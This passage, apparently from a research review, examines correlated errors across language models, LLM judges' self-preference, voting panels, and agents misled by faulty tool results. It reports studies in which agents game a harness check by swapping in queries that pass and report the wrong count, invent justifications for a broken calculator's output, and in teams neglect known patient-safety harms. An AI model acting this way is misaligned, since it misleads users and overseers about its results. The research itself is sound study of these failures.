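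Some of the shared failures came from the test. Two of the ten hardest questions depended on a resolution that the prompt did not include, and another concerned a court ruling too recent for the models' training data. One question had an option that read "thirty percent (10%)". In others the right answer was "both" or "none of the above", and the models tended to choose a concrete option instead. Adding a sixteenth model would not remove these common causes, but giving the models the missing documents would remove some of them.

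The study also grouped models by how often they chose the same option, and the groups reflected ability more than company. Claude Opus 4.5, for instance, was closer to Gemini 3.1 Pro than to Claude Sonnet 4.5. This doesn't show that strong models share their mistakes, because the measure counts agreement on correct answers as well as wrong ones, and two models that are both right on nearly 90 percent of questions will agree on most of them.

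### Agreement as a sign of correctness

When a model keeps repeating an answer, an agent's developer has only weak evidence that the answer is correct, according to *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026). The study used data from 53 participants in a graduate computer science course, who drew 50 answers per question from models in the GPT-4.1 family. Higher agreement went with more correct answers, with rank correlations between 0.20 and 0.59. On difficult science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80 percent of the time in 77 percent of cases, and its majority answer was wrong in 48 percent of those cases.

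Part of that consistency came from the order of the options rather than the science. When Ding shuffled the options, GPT-4.1's majority answer stayed the same in content in only 56 percent of cases, and a smaller model's did in 35 percent. The models also avoided option D, whatever it contained.

Ding then compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 of the questions. The chance figures here keep each model's preferences among letters:

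| Claude model | Questions both it and GPT-4.1 got wrong | Same wrong option | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 (67%) | 31% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 (71%) | 38% |
| Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 (50%) | 27% |

There are so few shared errors that a single question changes each percentage by 7 or 8 points, and the result for Opus 4.7 is not statistically significant. All four models answered the same six questions incorrectly, and Ding suspects that a minority of questions in the set are ambiguous or have the wrong answer in the key. The effect is in the same direction as in the much larger leaderboard study, but its size is very uncertain.

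### Predicting which models fail together

A developer who wants models with different weaknesses has to recognize them before they fail. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to do this from the models' ordinary writing. They collected 50 responses to each of 100 open-ended prompts from 38 models and measured how well a compression program could store two models' responses together. If *C*(*x*) is the compressed length of text *x*, and *xy* is the two texts joined, the distance between them is

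(*C*(*xy*) − min{*C*(*x*), *C*(*y*)}) / max{*C*(*x*), *C*(*y*)}.

Two texts that share many patterns have a small distance, because the program needs little extra space to store the second after the first. Tieman and Markou repeated the calculation with the bytes of every response in random order, then subtracted the part of the original distance that could be predicted from the shuffled text. The remainder reflects how the models arrange their text, not just which characters they use.

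They compared this distance with shared failures on ten unrelated benchmarks. To measure shared failure between two models, they took all cases in which at least one was wrong, calculated the share in which both gave the same wrong answer, and corrected it for chance. To estimate chance, they used the other 36 models to gauge how attractive each question's wrong answers were, rather than assuming that all were equally attractive.

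Pairs of models whose writing differed more shared fewer failures, with a partial rank correlation of −0.216 (95 percent interval −0.309 to −0.122) after allowing for accuracy and similarity of meaning. The estimate was negative on all ten benchmarks, though clearly different from zero on only four. The adjusted rate of shared failure was 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the least similar. This correlation explains only about 5 percent of the variation in rank, so it can only roughly predict how often a particular pair will fail together. Tieman and Markou did not test whether choosing dissimilar models improves a vote.

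### One model judging another

Developers often ask one model to mark another's answers. If the judge relies on its own knowledge, shared mistakes distort the marks in a predictable way. It marks an answer right when the answer matches its own, so

judged accuracy − true accuracy = P(both wrong, same answer) − P(model right, judge wrong).

In pair B from the earlier example, one model would give the other a score of 80 percent when the true score is 50 percent. In pair A, where the models share almost no mistakes, the judge would give 81.3 percent instead of 90 percent. On the leaderboards, Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated stronger ones.

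Excluding a model from judging its own work does not solve the problem. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark other models' free-text answers as right or wrong without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 after controlling for the evaluated model's accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B right 71 percent of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 67 percent, although on the multiple-choice version Qwen2.5-7B scored 41 percent and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51 percent.

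This favoritism is hard to measure, since a judge may prefer its own family's answers because they are better. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) analyzed 9,312 judgments by four families of models. Comparing how each judge treated its own family and the others made Qwen look biased by 16 percentage points and Yi not at all, but Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's the weakest. When Awuni and colleagues then compared how different judges treated the same family's answers, Qwen and Yi were equally biased, by 7.6 points, and the four families ranged from 3.4 to 8.4.

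Much of the judges' preference for their own family's answers may come from familiarity. Each word or word fragment in those answers was about twice as predictable to the judges as in other families' answers, and allowing for this reduced the estimated effect by 61 percent. Answer order was a bigger problem in practice. In 55 percent of comparisons, the judge changed its verdict when the two answers were swapped.

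Hiding who wrote an answer does little to reduce a model's bias toward its own answers. In a medical evaluation, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, and hiding the models' names removed only about 8 percent of the bias. This is consistent with the preference coming from the text itself.

*CAREBench* (2026), a test of child-safety risks, found no strong tendency for judges to pass their own family's answers more often. Its check compares how one judge treats different families. The same comparison was misleading in Yi's case, so the check could have missed a bias toward weak answers. However, the benchmark's conclusions about the models stayed much the same under different judges, except when Gemini 3.1 Pro judged alone, so any bias was probably too small to matter in this benchmark.

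### Panels of judges

Using several judges reduces the effect of one judge's favoritism, but their errors overlap too. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine worth about 2.2 independent judges. The panel scored 72.0 percent and its best member scored 71.8 percent. On two similar datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points.

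The nine judges were unanimous on 319 of the 1,000 questions and right on 290 of those, or 91 percent. Unanimous answers from independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right more than 99.9 percent of the time. All nine judges were wrong on 51 questions. They gave the same wrong answer on 29 of them, but on the other 22 their wrong answers differed, and the disagreement could have served as a warning. People also disagree on the questions in this set, so some of the errors are departures from majority opinion rather than plain mistakes.

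Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, included newer models, among them GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. The judges had to pick the better of two responses in 400 cases:

| Panel | Average accuracy of one judge | Error correlation | Effective number of judges | Accuracy of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
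| GPT, Claude and Grok | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| All eleven | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

GPT, Claude and Grok erred together 7.7 times as often as independence predicts. This ratio overstates the problem because accurate models would rarely err together if their errors were independent. Based on the averages in the table, two of these three judges are both wrong on about 5 percent of cases, compared with about 16 percent for two of the small models. The effective number of judges doesn't measure quality either, since the trio has the lowest effective number but the most accurate vote.

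Adding the five weak judges to the six strong ones raised the vote's accuracy by 1.5 points, or six cases. The weak judges may have helped because their errors had little in common with those of the strong judges. But Hossain and colleagues counted ties as wrong, and six judges can tie but eleven can't, so the extra judges may have helped only by breaking ties.

### When a vote beats the best model

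For three models, it is possible to work out exactly when voting pays. Let A be the most accurate, and count the vote as right if at least two models are right. The vote then differs from A only when B and C are both right and A is wrong, or the reverse:

gain = P(A wrong, B and C right) − P(A right, B and C wrong).

Suppose A is right 90 percent of the time and fails independently of the other two:

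| Accuracy of B and C | B and C both wrong | Gain from voting |
|---|---|---|
| 80% each | 4%, as if independent | +2.8 points |
| 70% each | 9%, as if independent | −3.2 points |
| 80% each | 12% | −3.6 points |

A vote among three models can fail because two are much weaker than the best one or because the models make the same mistakes, so a poor result alone doesn't show that their errors are correlated.

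Donghwan Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, checked all 4,060 possible groups of three from 30 models. The group's vote beat its best member in 10 percent of them. In every group, another member correctly answered a question that the best member missed, but the vote usually lost more correct answers than it gained. Among groups of similar accuracy, those whose members were more often wrong together gained less from voting.

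Picking the best model in a group after seeing the results overstates its accuracy, because part of its lead is luck. When Kim chose the best model on half of the questions and compared it with the vote on the other half, the vote won in 19 percent of groups. A developer with little test data also has to choose a model from limited results. One with no test data can only compare the vote with an average model, which is much easier to beat. Kohli points out that an influential earlier study in favor of panels used that easier comparison.

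*Diversity Matters* (2026) examined voting among 16 answers from the same model to questions about images. Small models, whose answers varied more, gained the most from voting, while large, consistent models gained very little.

*SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping products, used a panel of 21 judges, each with a different combination of model and prompt. The panel outperformed every one of its judges, although their average error correlation of 0.36 made them equivalent to only about 2.6 independent judges. The correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt.

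A few pairs of leading models may also be close to independent. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) scored ten models on 62 tasks and found a correlation of 0.12 between Claude and Gemini, the two with the best scores, while a cluster of other models averaged 0.90. This differs from the usual finding that better models make more similar errors, but 62 tasks is a small sample. In the forecasting study, the errors of Claude and Gemini had a correlation of 0.74, so models that are nearly independent on one kind of task may not be on another.

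### Agents in teams check less

All these studies have models answer separately. When agents work together, another kind of dependence can arise because each may leave the checking to the others. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one project manager and eight programmers, all running the same Claude model. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A missed case was fatal, but treatment was expensive, and no program could meet both the safety and cost targets.

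The teams' programs caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than a single agent's. The gap was 59 percentage points with Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models. It was about 35 points with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 points or less with the other two models. On a second task, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. The size of a model's gap on one task therefore didn't predict its gap on the other.

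To find out why, Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the transcripts of the sepsis runs and label whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. Teams of Mythos Preview agents did all three less often than single agents. In a regression across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. The gap fell to 18 points after controlling for testing, to 17 after also controlling for noticing harm, and to 4 after also controlling for attempts at a fix. Failing to act on a known problem therefore seems to have mattered more than failing to find it. However, the labeling model had access to each run's final score, which could have biased its labels, and the same behaviors explained much less of the gap on the recommender task.

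A loss of effort like this can cancel the benefit of a second checker even if the two fail independently. If a checker working alone would catch 80 percent of mistakes, but each of two checkers catches only 50 percent because the other is there, together they catch 75 percent.

Having the agents review each other's work did not reliably close the gap, even when reviewers were instructed to look for safety problems in the whole system. In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote a document of safety requirements, and one programmer became responsible for the safety of the finished program, with authority to change anyone's code. On the sepsis task, this brought teams of every model back to about the level of a single agent, but on the recommender task, Opus 4.6 teams remained 8 points behind.

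## Agents given wrong tool results

An agent working alone can fail at any of three steps when a tool returns a wrong result. To avoid billing at the December exchange rate, the invoice agent has to notice something odd, such as the date attached to the rate. It then has to trust that clue over the official-looking number. Finally, it has to act, for instance by fetching another rate or holding the invoice. A wrong final answer doesn't show which step failed, so the more informative experiments also record what the agent wrote and which tools it called before answering.

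### A broken calculator

Sun and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind in 2024, on models that are now long out of date. They generated 300 arithmetic problems such as 9 × (20 + 7) and showed each model the problem together with a calculator's output, which was always wrong. Where the answer was 25, the calculator might show 21, 205 or −25. The table gives the share of problems that each model answered correctly:

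| Model | No calculator, best prompt | Broken calculator | Broken, with step-by-step reasoning | Broken, with reasoning and a disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 85% | 23% | 46% | 81% |
| GPT-4 | 90% | 76% | 86% | 89% |
| Command-R | 63% | 16% | 29% | 42% |
| Command-R+ | 77% | 57% | 60% | 84% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 90% | 84% | 93% | 95% |

The paper describes the models' typical mistake as copying the calculator's number and inventing a justification for it, but doesn't report how often they copied it. The disclaimer, which said the tool could be wrong and asked the model to verify the output, brought GPT-3.5 most of the way back to its unaided score.

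In another test, the models only had to accept or reject the calculator's output, and half of the 600 outputs were right. GPT-3.5 could often spot a wrong number that it would otherwise have passed on. It judged 79 percent of the outputs correctly without any disclaimer, so it must have rejected at least 58 percent of the wrong ones. When it had to answer those same problems, it got only 23 percent right, although it could solve 61 percent when asked plainly without a calculator.

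Models rejected wrong outputs more often when more of the characters had changed, while the size of the numerical difference mattered much less. They rejected outputs far less often when the answers were above a million.

Sun and colleagues also tested models on errors that nobody had planted. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 had to accept or reject the outputs of a simulated household robot's object detector and action planner, both of which make mistakes of their own. The best F1 scores, which penalize both missed errors and false alarms, were between 60 and 69 out of 100. The models often rejected detector outputs whose mistakes didn't affect the robot's task. These results don't prove that natural errors are harder to judge than planted ones, because judging images is so different from judging arithmetic.

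### One wrong value in a half-finished job

The RITE benchmark of Zhang and colleagues tests newer models on longer tasks. They took nine e-commerce workflows from a company's internal platform, such as recommending products or summarizing a sales livestream, ran them on inputs from production logs and recorded every tool call. They then cut the recordings at values that later steps depend on. Each of the resulting 167 cases has three versions: one with the correct value, one with a plausible wrong value, and one with an obvious failure such as an error message. The agent reads the recording up to the cut and continues on its own for up to 25 steps.

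In one case, a record of someone reading about stocks became a record of someone reading about cats. In another, a time window moved by 140 seconds. The agent can always recover by repeating the original tool call, which returns the correct value.

The ten models were Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, five large open-weight models and three smaller ones. Their results fell within these ranges:

| Version of the task | Noticed a problem and responded | Finished correctly |
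|---|---|---|
| Correct value | not applicable | 72–83% |
| Plausible wrong value | 21–34% | 28–40% |
| Obvious failure | 47–59% | 51–56% |

An agent counted as having noticed the anomaly only if it wrote about it and took some step to remedy it. The measure therefore leaves out agents that had doubts but carried on, which may be why the rate is only about half even when the failure is obvious.

Agents rarely tried the simplest remedy, calling the original tool again. They did so in 147 of the 1,575 runs with a wrong value, and got the correct value in 87 of those 147. Among runs where the agent was counted as noticing the wrong value, 66 percent succeeded if it called the tool again and 39 percent if it did not. Some of that difference may be because agents tend to repeat the call in easier cases.

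An agent can correct a wrong value and still give a wrong answer. In one run, Qwen3.6-35B had inherited the shifted time window and had to find the last comment in a livestream's opening stage. It called the tool again, got the correct window and fetched the right comments. But another tool returned no information about the stages, so the model made up a ten-minute opening stage and picked the wrong comment. In another run, GLM-5.2 never questioned the cat article. It found nothing about finance in the user's video history, took that as evidence that the user was interested in pets, and recommended canned cat food and litter boxes.

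Wrong numbers were the easiest errors to notice. Wrong categories did the most damage, probably because a category like "pets" looks wrong only to someone who already knows that the user follows the stock market. When a category was too broad or too narrow, the models' success rate fell to 18 percent of its normal level.

Zhang and colleagues then told three of the models to treat every tool result as possibly unreliable and to consider whether it needed checking. All three detected more errors and repeated more calls, and GLM-5.2 repeated more than three times as many. Success rates rose only modestly, and Claude Opus 4.8's did not rise.

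The absolute success rates are uncertain because a language model marked the answers. In a sample of 100 runs, most of the human markers accepted 89 answers, while the model accepted 69. The same model marked all three versions of every task, so comparisons between versions are more reliable than any single percentage.

### Doubting a result and using it anyway

Fourteen models from five developers took part in a test of three other kinds of tool. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, altered the results of web searches, document summaries written by another model, and calculations by a code executor. They also asked each model the search and calculation questions without a tool, and had a comparable no-tool test for the summaries. This let them measure how often a false result displaced an answer the model could already give:

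| Tool | Used the false content | Used it where the model was right without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Summaries by another model | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | 35.5% | 33.5% |

The models also gave up correct answers about facts that never change, where preferring a search result to memory is less sensible than it is for facts that change quickly. All 14 knew that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched to Albert II, a monkey, after reading altered search results. On a smaller set of questions, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 used the false answer about half the time.

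The models repeated implausible answers less often. When the search results gave an unrelated answer, such as "11" for the German chancellor, the models still repeated it in 12.6 percent of runs.

The agents often made more tool calls when the results were false, and their written reasoning sometimes questioned a result or even contained the correct value. But they still gave the user the false value, rarely with a warning. Prompts that told them to verify results made this less common for all three tools and lowered accuracy only slightly when the results were correct. Labeling a search source as unreliable helped somewhat.

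A check helps only if it has access to better evidence. Tao and Yin (2026), in *When Tools Silently Lie*, altered the results of data-analysis tools but left the underlying tables intact. For example, a tool might report the highest revenue correctly but name the wrong store, an error the agent could find by reading the rows. Success on 118 tasks fell by 26 to 39 percentage points across three agent frameworks running a GPT model.

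They separately counted the runs in which an agent adopted the false answer without flagging or checking it. In one framework, GPT-5.4-mini did so in 79 percent of the numerical tasks in which it received a false result, compared with 26 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. When only the first result was false, running the task a second time helped considerably, even without an instruction to verify anything. When later results could be false too, some agents checked, received another false result and adopted it. An agent that asks the exchange-rate service for the 1 January rate a second time faces the same risk.

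### Undisclosed limits in real scientific tools

In all these experiments except the robot test, researchers inserted the errors on purpose. In *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026) instead looked for limits that already exist in ToolUniverse, a collection of tools that connects agents to scientific databases. A request passes through several layers: the database, the application programming interface (API) that lets other programs query it, and the wrapper, which is code that presents the API to the agent as a tool. Information can disappear at any layer without an error message.

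An AI agent read the documentation, release notes and bug reports for each database and listed places where the website, the API and the wrapper seemed to differ. A second agent then received ordinary research questions that depended on the suspected gap, with no hint that anything might be missing. The auditors repeated each test with further questions, and two of them checked the results for 15 databases by hand. Of 198 test cases, 91 were confirmed failures. Of these, 52 came from the API, 25 from the wrapper, and only a few from the agent misreading a complete result.

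Some examples show how ordinary these limits are:

- A search of EMDB, an archive of molecular structures, returns at most 1,000 records, although the archive holds more than 61,000. An agent can mistake the first 1,000 for the full set.
- The wrapper for BV-BRC, a database of microbial genomes, drops the scores for genome quality, so an agent can't tell a good genome from a contaminated one.
- ChIP-Atlas, a database of gene regulation, merges a protein with its chemically modified form, although the difference can matter biologically.
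- Asked about studies with "FDAAA 801 violations", the agent searched ClinicalTrials.gov for the whole phrase and got an empty result. The correct search term was "FDAAA 801".

Every test started from a suspected problem, so the 46 percent share of failures is not an estimate of how often these tools fail, and Singh and colleagues warn against reading it that way. They observed that their agent usually told the user about obvious failures, such as a refused login, but often didn't mention that a list might be incomplete.

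Natural faults like these differ from inserted ones in ways that matter for an agent. An experimenter who changes one value knows the right answer and can run the same task with and without the error, so the effect is easy to measure. In RITE, the inserted error disappears when the agent repeats the call, whereas a limit built into an API or wrapper affects every call until someone changes the code. Such a limit also tends to leave something out rather than state something false, so the response may contain nothing odd to notice. A second tool that uses the same API will have the same gap, which makes the API a shared cause of failure.

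Experiments also contain far more errors than normal use. An agent that distrusted every result would do well on tasks with inserted faults, so a good score on those tasks means little unless the agent also handles correct results well.

### Checking a count with further queries

Some natural faults produce wrong numbers. Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, sent slightly wrong requests to 15 public research APIs. Ten ignored at least one misnamed filter and returned the count for the whole collection with a success code. For one request, the chemistry database ChEMBL returned a count of 2,921,148, which is 691 times the correct count of 4,225. Some APIs also ignored a filter whose value contained a typo, or returned fewer records than requested. Eleven of the 15 had at least one such silent fault.

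A wrong count of this kind has the right format and contains no contradiction, so even a careful reader can't find the error from the response alone. Dip and colleagues built a system called SilentGuard, which is part of the harness around the model and looks for evidence of such errors by sending further queries to the same API.

The main check uses a rule that any correct count must obey. Suppose a catalogue has 120 samples that passed quality control, of which 30 are tumor samples. The number that passed and are tumors, plus the number that passed and are not tumors, must equal the number that passed: 30 + 90 = 120. If the API ignores the tumor filter, it returns 120 for all three queries, and 120 + 120 is not 120. In general, for conditions *A* and *B*,

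N(*A* and *B*) + N(*A* and not *B*) = N(*A*),

where N is the count that the API returns. The harness repeats the test for each condition in the request. This is an acceptance test that needs neither the right answer nor a second database.

If a count fails, the harness resends the request once. If the second count also fails, the harness removes the number before the agent can read it, and from then on accepts only a count that has passed. After rejecting two unverified answers, it replies that the count cannot be determined.

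### Warnings, permission and enforcement

To find out which part of this design matters, Dip and colleagues gave seven open-weight models 36 counting tasks on a simulated catalogue of 400 records. They inserted six types of fault into the catalogue's API, and each fault persisted however often the agent asked. Some comparisons used a separate language model as a judge, with or without the results of the extra queries:

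| Method | Wrong answers with a fault | Right answers without a fault |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 74.0% | 84.9% |
| Judge without the extra queries, gives advice | 71.7% | 80.7% |
| Judge without the extra queries, blocks results | 70.8% | 83.7% |
| Judge with the extra queries, gives advice | 71.2% | 86.5% |
| Judge with the extra queries, blocks results | 6.1% | 81.7% |
| Warning from the check | 70.1% | 86.3% |
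| Warning, and the agent may answer "cannot be determined" | 18.2% | 83.5% |
| SilentGuard | 1.7% | 84.9% |

Blocking did not help without the extra queries, because the judge could not tell which counts were wrong. With the queries, the judge flagged 82.4 percent of the faulty runs. But when the judge could only advise, the agent still reported the flagged number in 77.4 percent of flagged runs.

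These agents detected the warning and seem to have treated it as somewhat credible, but they still gave a number. In a version of the test with warnings, their stated confidence fell from 1.00 on fault-free tasks to 0.43, and 40 percent of the wrong answers mentioned the warning. When the prompt let them answer that the count could not be determined, wrong answers after a warning fell from 70.1 to 18.2 percent. Much of the failure therefore came from a tendency to always give a number, which a short instruction could change. With the same permission but no evidence from the check, 73.3 percent of answers were wrong.

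Permission worked very unevenly, however. Between 0 and 59 percent of answers remained wrong, depending on the model, and the newer GPT-5.6 models varied as well:

| Model | No protection | Warning | Warning and permission | SilentGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.4% | 11.3% | 2.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 62.3% | 53.9% | 35.9% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 59.0% | 63.2% | 45.1% | 1.4% |

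Sol gave the most wrong answers without protection and responded best to a warning, so one result would not have predicted the other. Only enforcement by the harness kept wrong answers low for every model. Asking the three models to run the check themselves also cut wrong answers, to 4.5 percent on average, but their accuracy on fault-free tasks fell from 92.1 to 20.4 percent, apparently because they mostly refused to answer.

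Results also depend on how the check is enforced. In one variant, the harness accepted only verified counts but left the failed count visible, and the GPT-5.6 models gave wrong answers in 33.9 percent of runs. About half of the open-weight models' wrong answers in this variant came from agents that tried other queries until one passed the check, then reported that query's count as the answer to the original question.

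SilentGuard avoids wrong answers mostly by declining to answer. With a fault present, it declared the count undeterminable in 95.8 percent of runs, and right answers fell from 16.4 to 2.4 percent. Most of the lost right answers probably came from a fault that broke only queries containing "not". That fault often left the agent's own count correct but made the check's queries fail, so the harness withheld the count. Dip and colleagues estimate that if a quarter of tasks encountered a fault, SilentGuard would answer 67 percent of all tasks, and 3.3 percent of those answers would be wrong. An unprotected agent would answer 90 percent, and 24.6 percent of its answers would be wrong.

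The check also misses some faults. If an API treats "tumor" as matching every word that begins with those letters, it returns too many records, but the counts still add up. On six new types of fault, which Dip and colleagues devised after finalizing the design, the check reduced wrong answers only from 61.1 to 24.5 percent. All the remaining wrong answers came from faults that the check can't detect. An alternative that tried to repair counts instead of withholding them gave wrong answers 47.2 percent of the time on these faults, and it marked nearly half of those wrong answers as verified.

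With real APIs, a simpler check worked about as well as SilentGuard. Agents received documentation with one filter name slightly wrong, and 89.8 percent of their answers were wrong. SilentGuard reduced that to 21.3 percent, and rejecting any filter name missing from the API's published list reduced it to 21.0 percent. The rejection exposed the error so that the agent could correct it. Right answers rose from 3.5 to about 70 percent, probably because the rejection message listed the valid names.

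Repeating every call left 74.4 percent of answers wrong on the simulated catalogue, where the faults persist. It beat SilentGuard on a different benchmark when the faults cleared after one or two calls, but there it also repeated bookings, payments or messages more than twice per run.

### Which source agents follow

None of these experiments gave an agent two independent tools for the same question and varied which one was right. Yang and colleagues tested pairs of tools, but the agent used them in sequence, looking up a fact with one and using it in a calculation with the other. The agents solved more than 98 percent of these tasks when both results were correct and between 20 and 26 percent when both were altered.

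The nearest evidence on open conflicts comes from *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (2026), which gave models written summaries, numerical data and an outside tool's forecasts that supported incompatible conclusions. Each model had its own consistent preferences. Models generally followed the more recent source more consistently than the one described as more reliable, and an outside forecast could outweigh direct evidence that contradicted it. A preference for recent data would lead the invoice agent to choose the 2 January rate over the 31 December rate, which happens to be right under this contract but would be wrong under one that requires the previous working day's rate.

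How a result reaches the agent can also matter. In Yang and colleagues' arithmetic tests, models adopted a false number much more often when it came from the code executor than when the user supplied the same output. It made little difference whether search results and summaries came from a tool or the user.

Experiments more often study conflicts between a tool's answer and a model's memory, but the remembered answer isn't always right. *MemToC* (2026) therefore controls whether the tool's answer is right and separately measures whether the model has the right answer in memory. This distinguishes a model that selectively rejects false results from one that ignores all tool results and so misses new information, such as yesterday's court ruling or today's exchange rate.

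Sometimes an agent can settle the conflict itself. *When Tools Lie* (2026) describes a Claude Sonnet agent whose tool returned 88/5 for 2*x*² − 2 at *x* = 3. The agent worked out 16 itself, repeated the call, got 16 and submitted that. A Claude Haiku agent received only the root 8 for a quadratic equation, noted that such equations usually have two solutions, and found the missing root 3 by factoring. Unlike repeating the call, the Haiku agent's approach would also work with a tool that always makes the same mistake.

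An exchange rate can't be checked by such a calculation. When an agent can't resolve a conflict between sources, *AgentAbstain* (2026) requires it to tell the user that they disagree and not to carry out the disputed action. Silently picking one source counts as a failure. An invoice agent that received two different rates would therefore pass only if it reported both and held the bill.

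## What agreement between two tools or two models is worth

An agent that holds the bill when two exchange rates differ will send it when they match. How safe that is depends on how often the two sources return the same wrong answer.

### The probability that an agreed answer is wrong

Suppose each question has one correct answer, and each of two sources is wrong with probability *p*. Let *j* be the probability that both are wrong on the same question, and *s* the probability that they give the same wrong answer when both are wrong.

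At least one source is wrong with probability 2*p* − *j*, because adding the two error rates counts the joint failures twice. Both are therefore right with probability 1 − 2*p* + *j*. They share a wrong answer with probability *js*. These are the only two ways to agree, so

P(wrong, given agreement) = *js* / (*js* + 1 − 2*p* + *j*).

Comparing the sources misses one source's mistake only when the other repeats it, so the comparison catches a share 1 − *js*/*p* of that source's mistakes. With *p* = 0.05, two sets of assumptions give very different results:

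| | Independent failures | Shared failures |
|---|---|---|
| Both wrong (*j*) | 0.0025 | 0.02 |
| Same wrong answer when both are wrong (*s*) | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Sources agree | 90.3% | 93.2% |
| Agreed answer is wrong | 0.03% | 1.3% |
| Mistakes of one source caught | 99.5% | 76% |

These inputs are illustrative, not measured, although some pairs of language models share wrong answers about as often as the second column assumes. In the first column, agreement makes an answer about 180 times less likely to be wrong, compared with only about 4 times in the second. The sources with shared failures also agree more often, so a high agreement rate is no reason to trust a pair.

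If the sources always make the same mistakes, *j* = *p* and *s* = 1, and the formula gives *p*, so the second source adds nothing. Agreement can make an answer less trustworthy than a single source's answer only if *p* is above one half. Suppose two services each substitute the previous day's rate on 60 percent of closing days, independently, and make no other mistakes. Two matching answers for a closing day are wrong with probability 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16), or 69 percent. An agent that knows it is asking about a closing day should use the error rates for closing days, even if both services are very accurate on average.

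### Why the number of possible answers matters

*Reliability of Voting in Fault-Tolerant Software Systems for Small Output Spaces* (McAllister, Sun and Vouk, 1987) proposed a model of voting that separates agreement from correctness. The difference is largest when few answers are possible. If a question has *r* possible answers and all the wrong ones are equally likely, two sources that err independently will match with probability 1/(*r* − 1) when both are wrong. With two possible answers, they always match when both are wrong, which Kim, Vouk and McAllister call a real safety problem for voting in *A Practical Implementation of Maximum Likelihood Voting*.

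In the independent example, *s* = 0.1 corresponds to 11 possible answers. A yes-or-no question would raise *s* to 1 and increase the probability of a wrong agreed answer about tenfold, to 0.28 percent. Asking two models what the rate was is therefore a better check than asking both whether 1.1234 is right. It also helps if the agent compares more of each reply, such as the rate's date as well as the rate, because two wrong replies then have to match on both.

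But wrong answers are seldom equally likely. If the *k*th wrong answer makes up a share *q*ₖ of all wrong answers, then *s* is the sum of the squares *q*ₖ². The programs that mishandled *i* > *j* in van der Meulen's number-sequence problem mostly returned 0, 1 or −1, and 0 was by far the most common. Two programs picked at random from this group give the same wrong answer 69 percent of the time.

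Ding's data on repeated answers from the same model support the same conclusion. The models answered science questions with four options and mathematics problems whose answers could be any whole number from 0 to 999. In all six comparisons, agreement predicted correctness better on the mathematics problems. In one, the correlation was 0.59 for mathematics and 0.30 for science. The subjects also differ, so the number of possible answers may not fully explain the gap.

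### Estimating how often two sources share a mistake

To estimate *j* and *s*, a developer needs requests with known right answers. The developer sends *n* such requests to both sources, then counts the requests that both get wrong (*b*) and those on which they give the same wrong answer (*m*). *j* is about *b*/*n*, *s* is about *m*/*b*, and their product is about *m*/*n*. The separate figures help to show why the sources fail together. A high *j* with a low *s* suggests that some requests are hard for both sources, while a high *s* suggests common data or a common misconception.

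The test requests must resemble real use. Littlewood and colleagues stress that a program's reliability is always specific to a particular environment, and that test cases must be statistically representative of that environment. If two services both fail on every closing day, a test that covers only working days will miss those shared failures.

Shared mistakes are rare, so measuring their rate takes many labeled cases. In the independent example, the sources share a wrong answer once in 4,000 requests. A test of 1,000 requests would have a 78 percent chance of finding none, and finding none would only rule out rates above about 3 in 1,000, twelve times the true rate. The relative uncertainty of a count *m* is roughly 1/√*m*, so reducing it to 20 percent takes 25 shared mistakes, or about 100,000 labeled requests. The shared-failure example needs fewer requests, since 1,000 would produce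 about 12 shared mistakes, which is compatible with true rates between 0.6 and 2.1 percent.

Wrong labels make two tools appear to share mistakes they didn't make, on four or five of every 1,000 requests if one label in 200 is wrong. Labels decided by a vote hide real shared mistakes. *Truth Finding on the Deep Web* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2015) compared stock data from 55 websites and flight data from 38. It took a vote among Nasdaq, Yahoo Finance, Google Finance, MSN Money and Bloomberg as the correct stock data, so a mistake shared by most of the five would have counted as correct.

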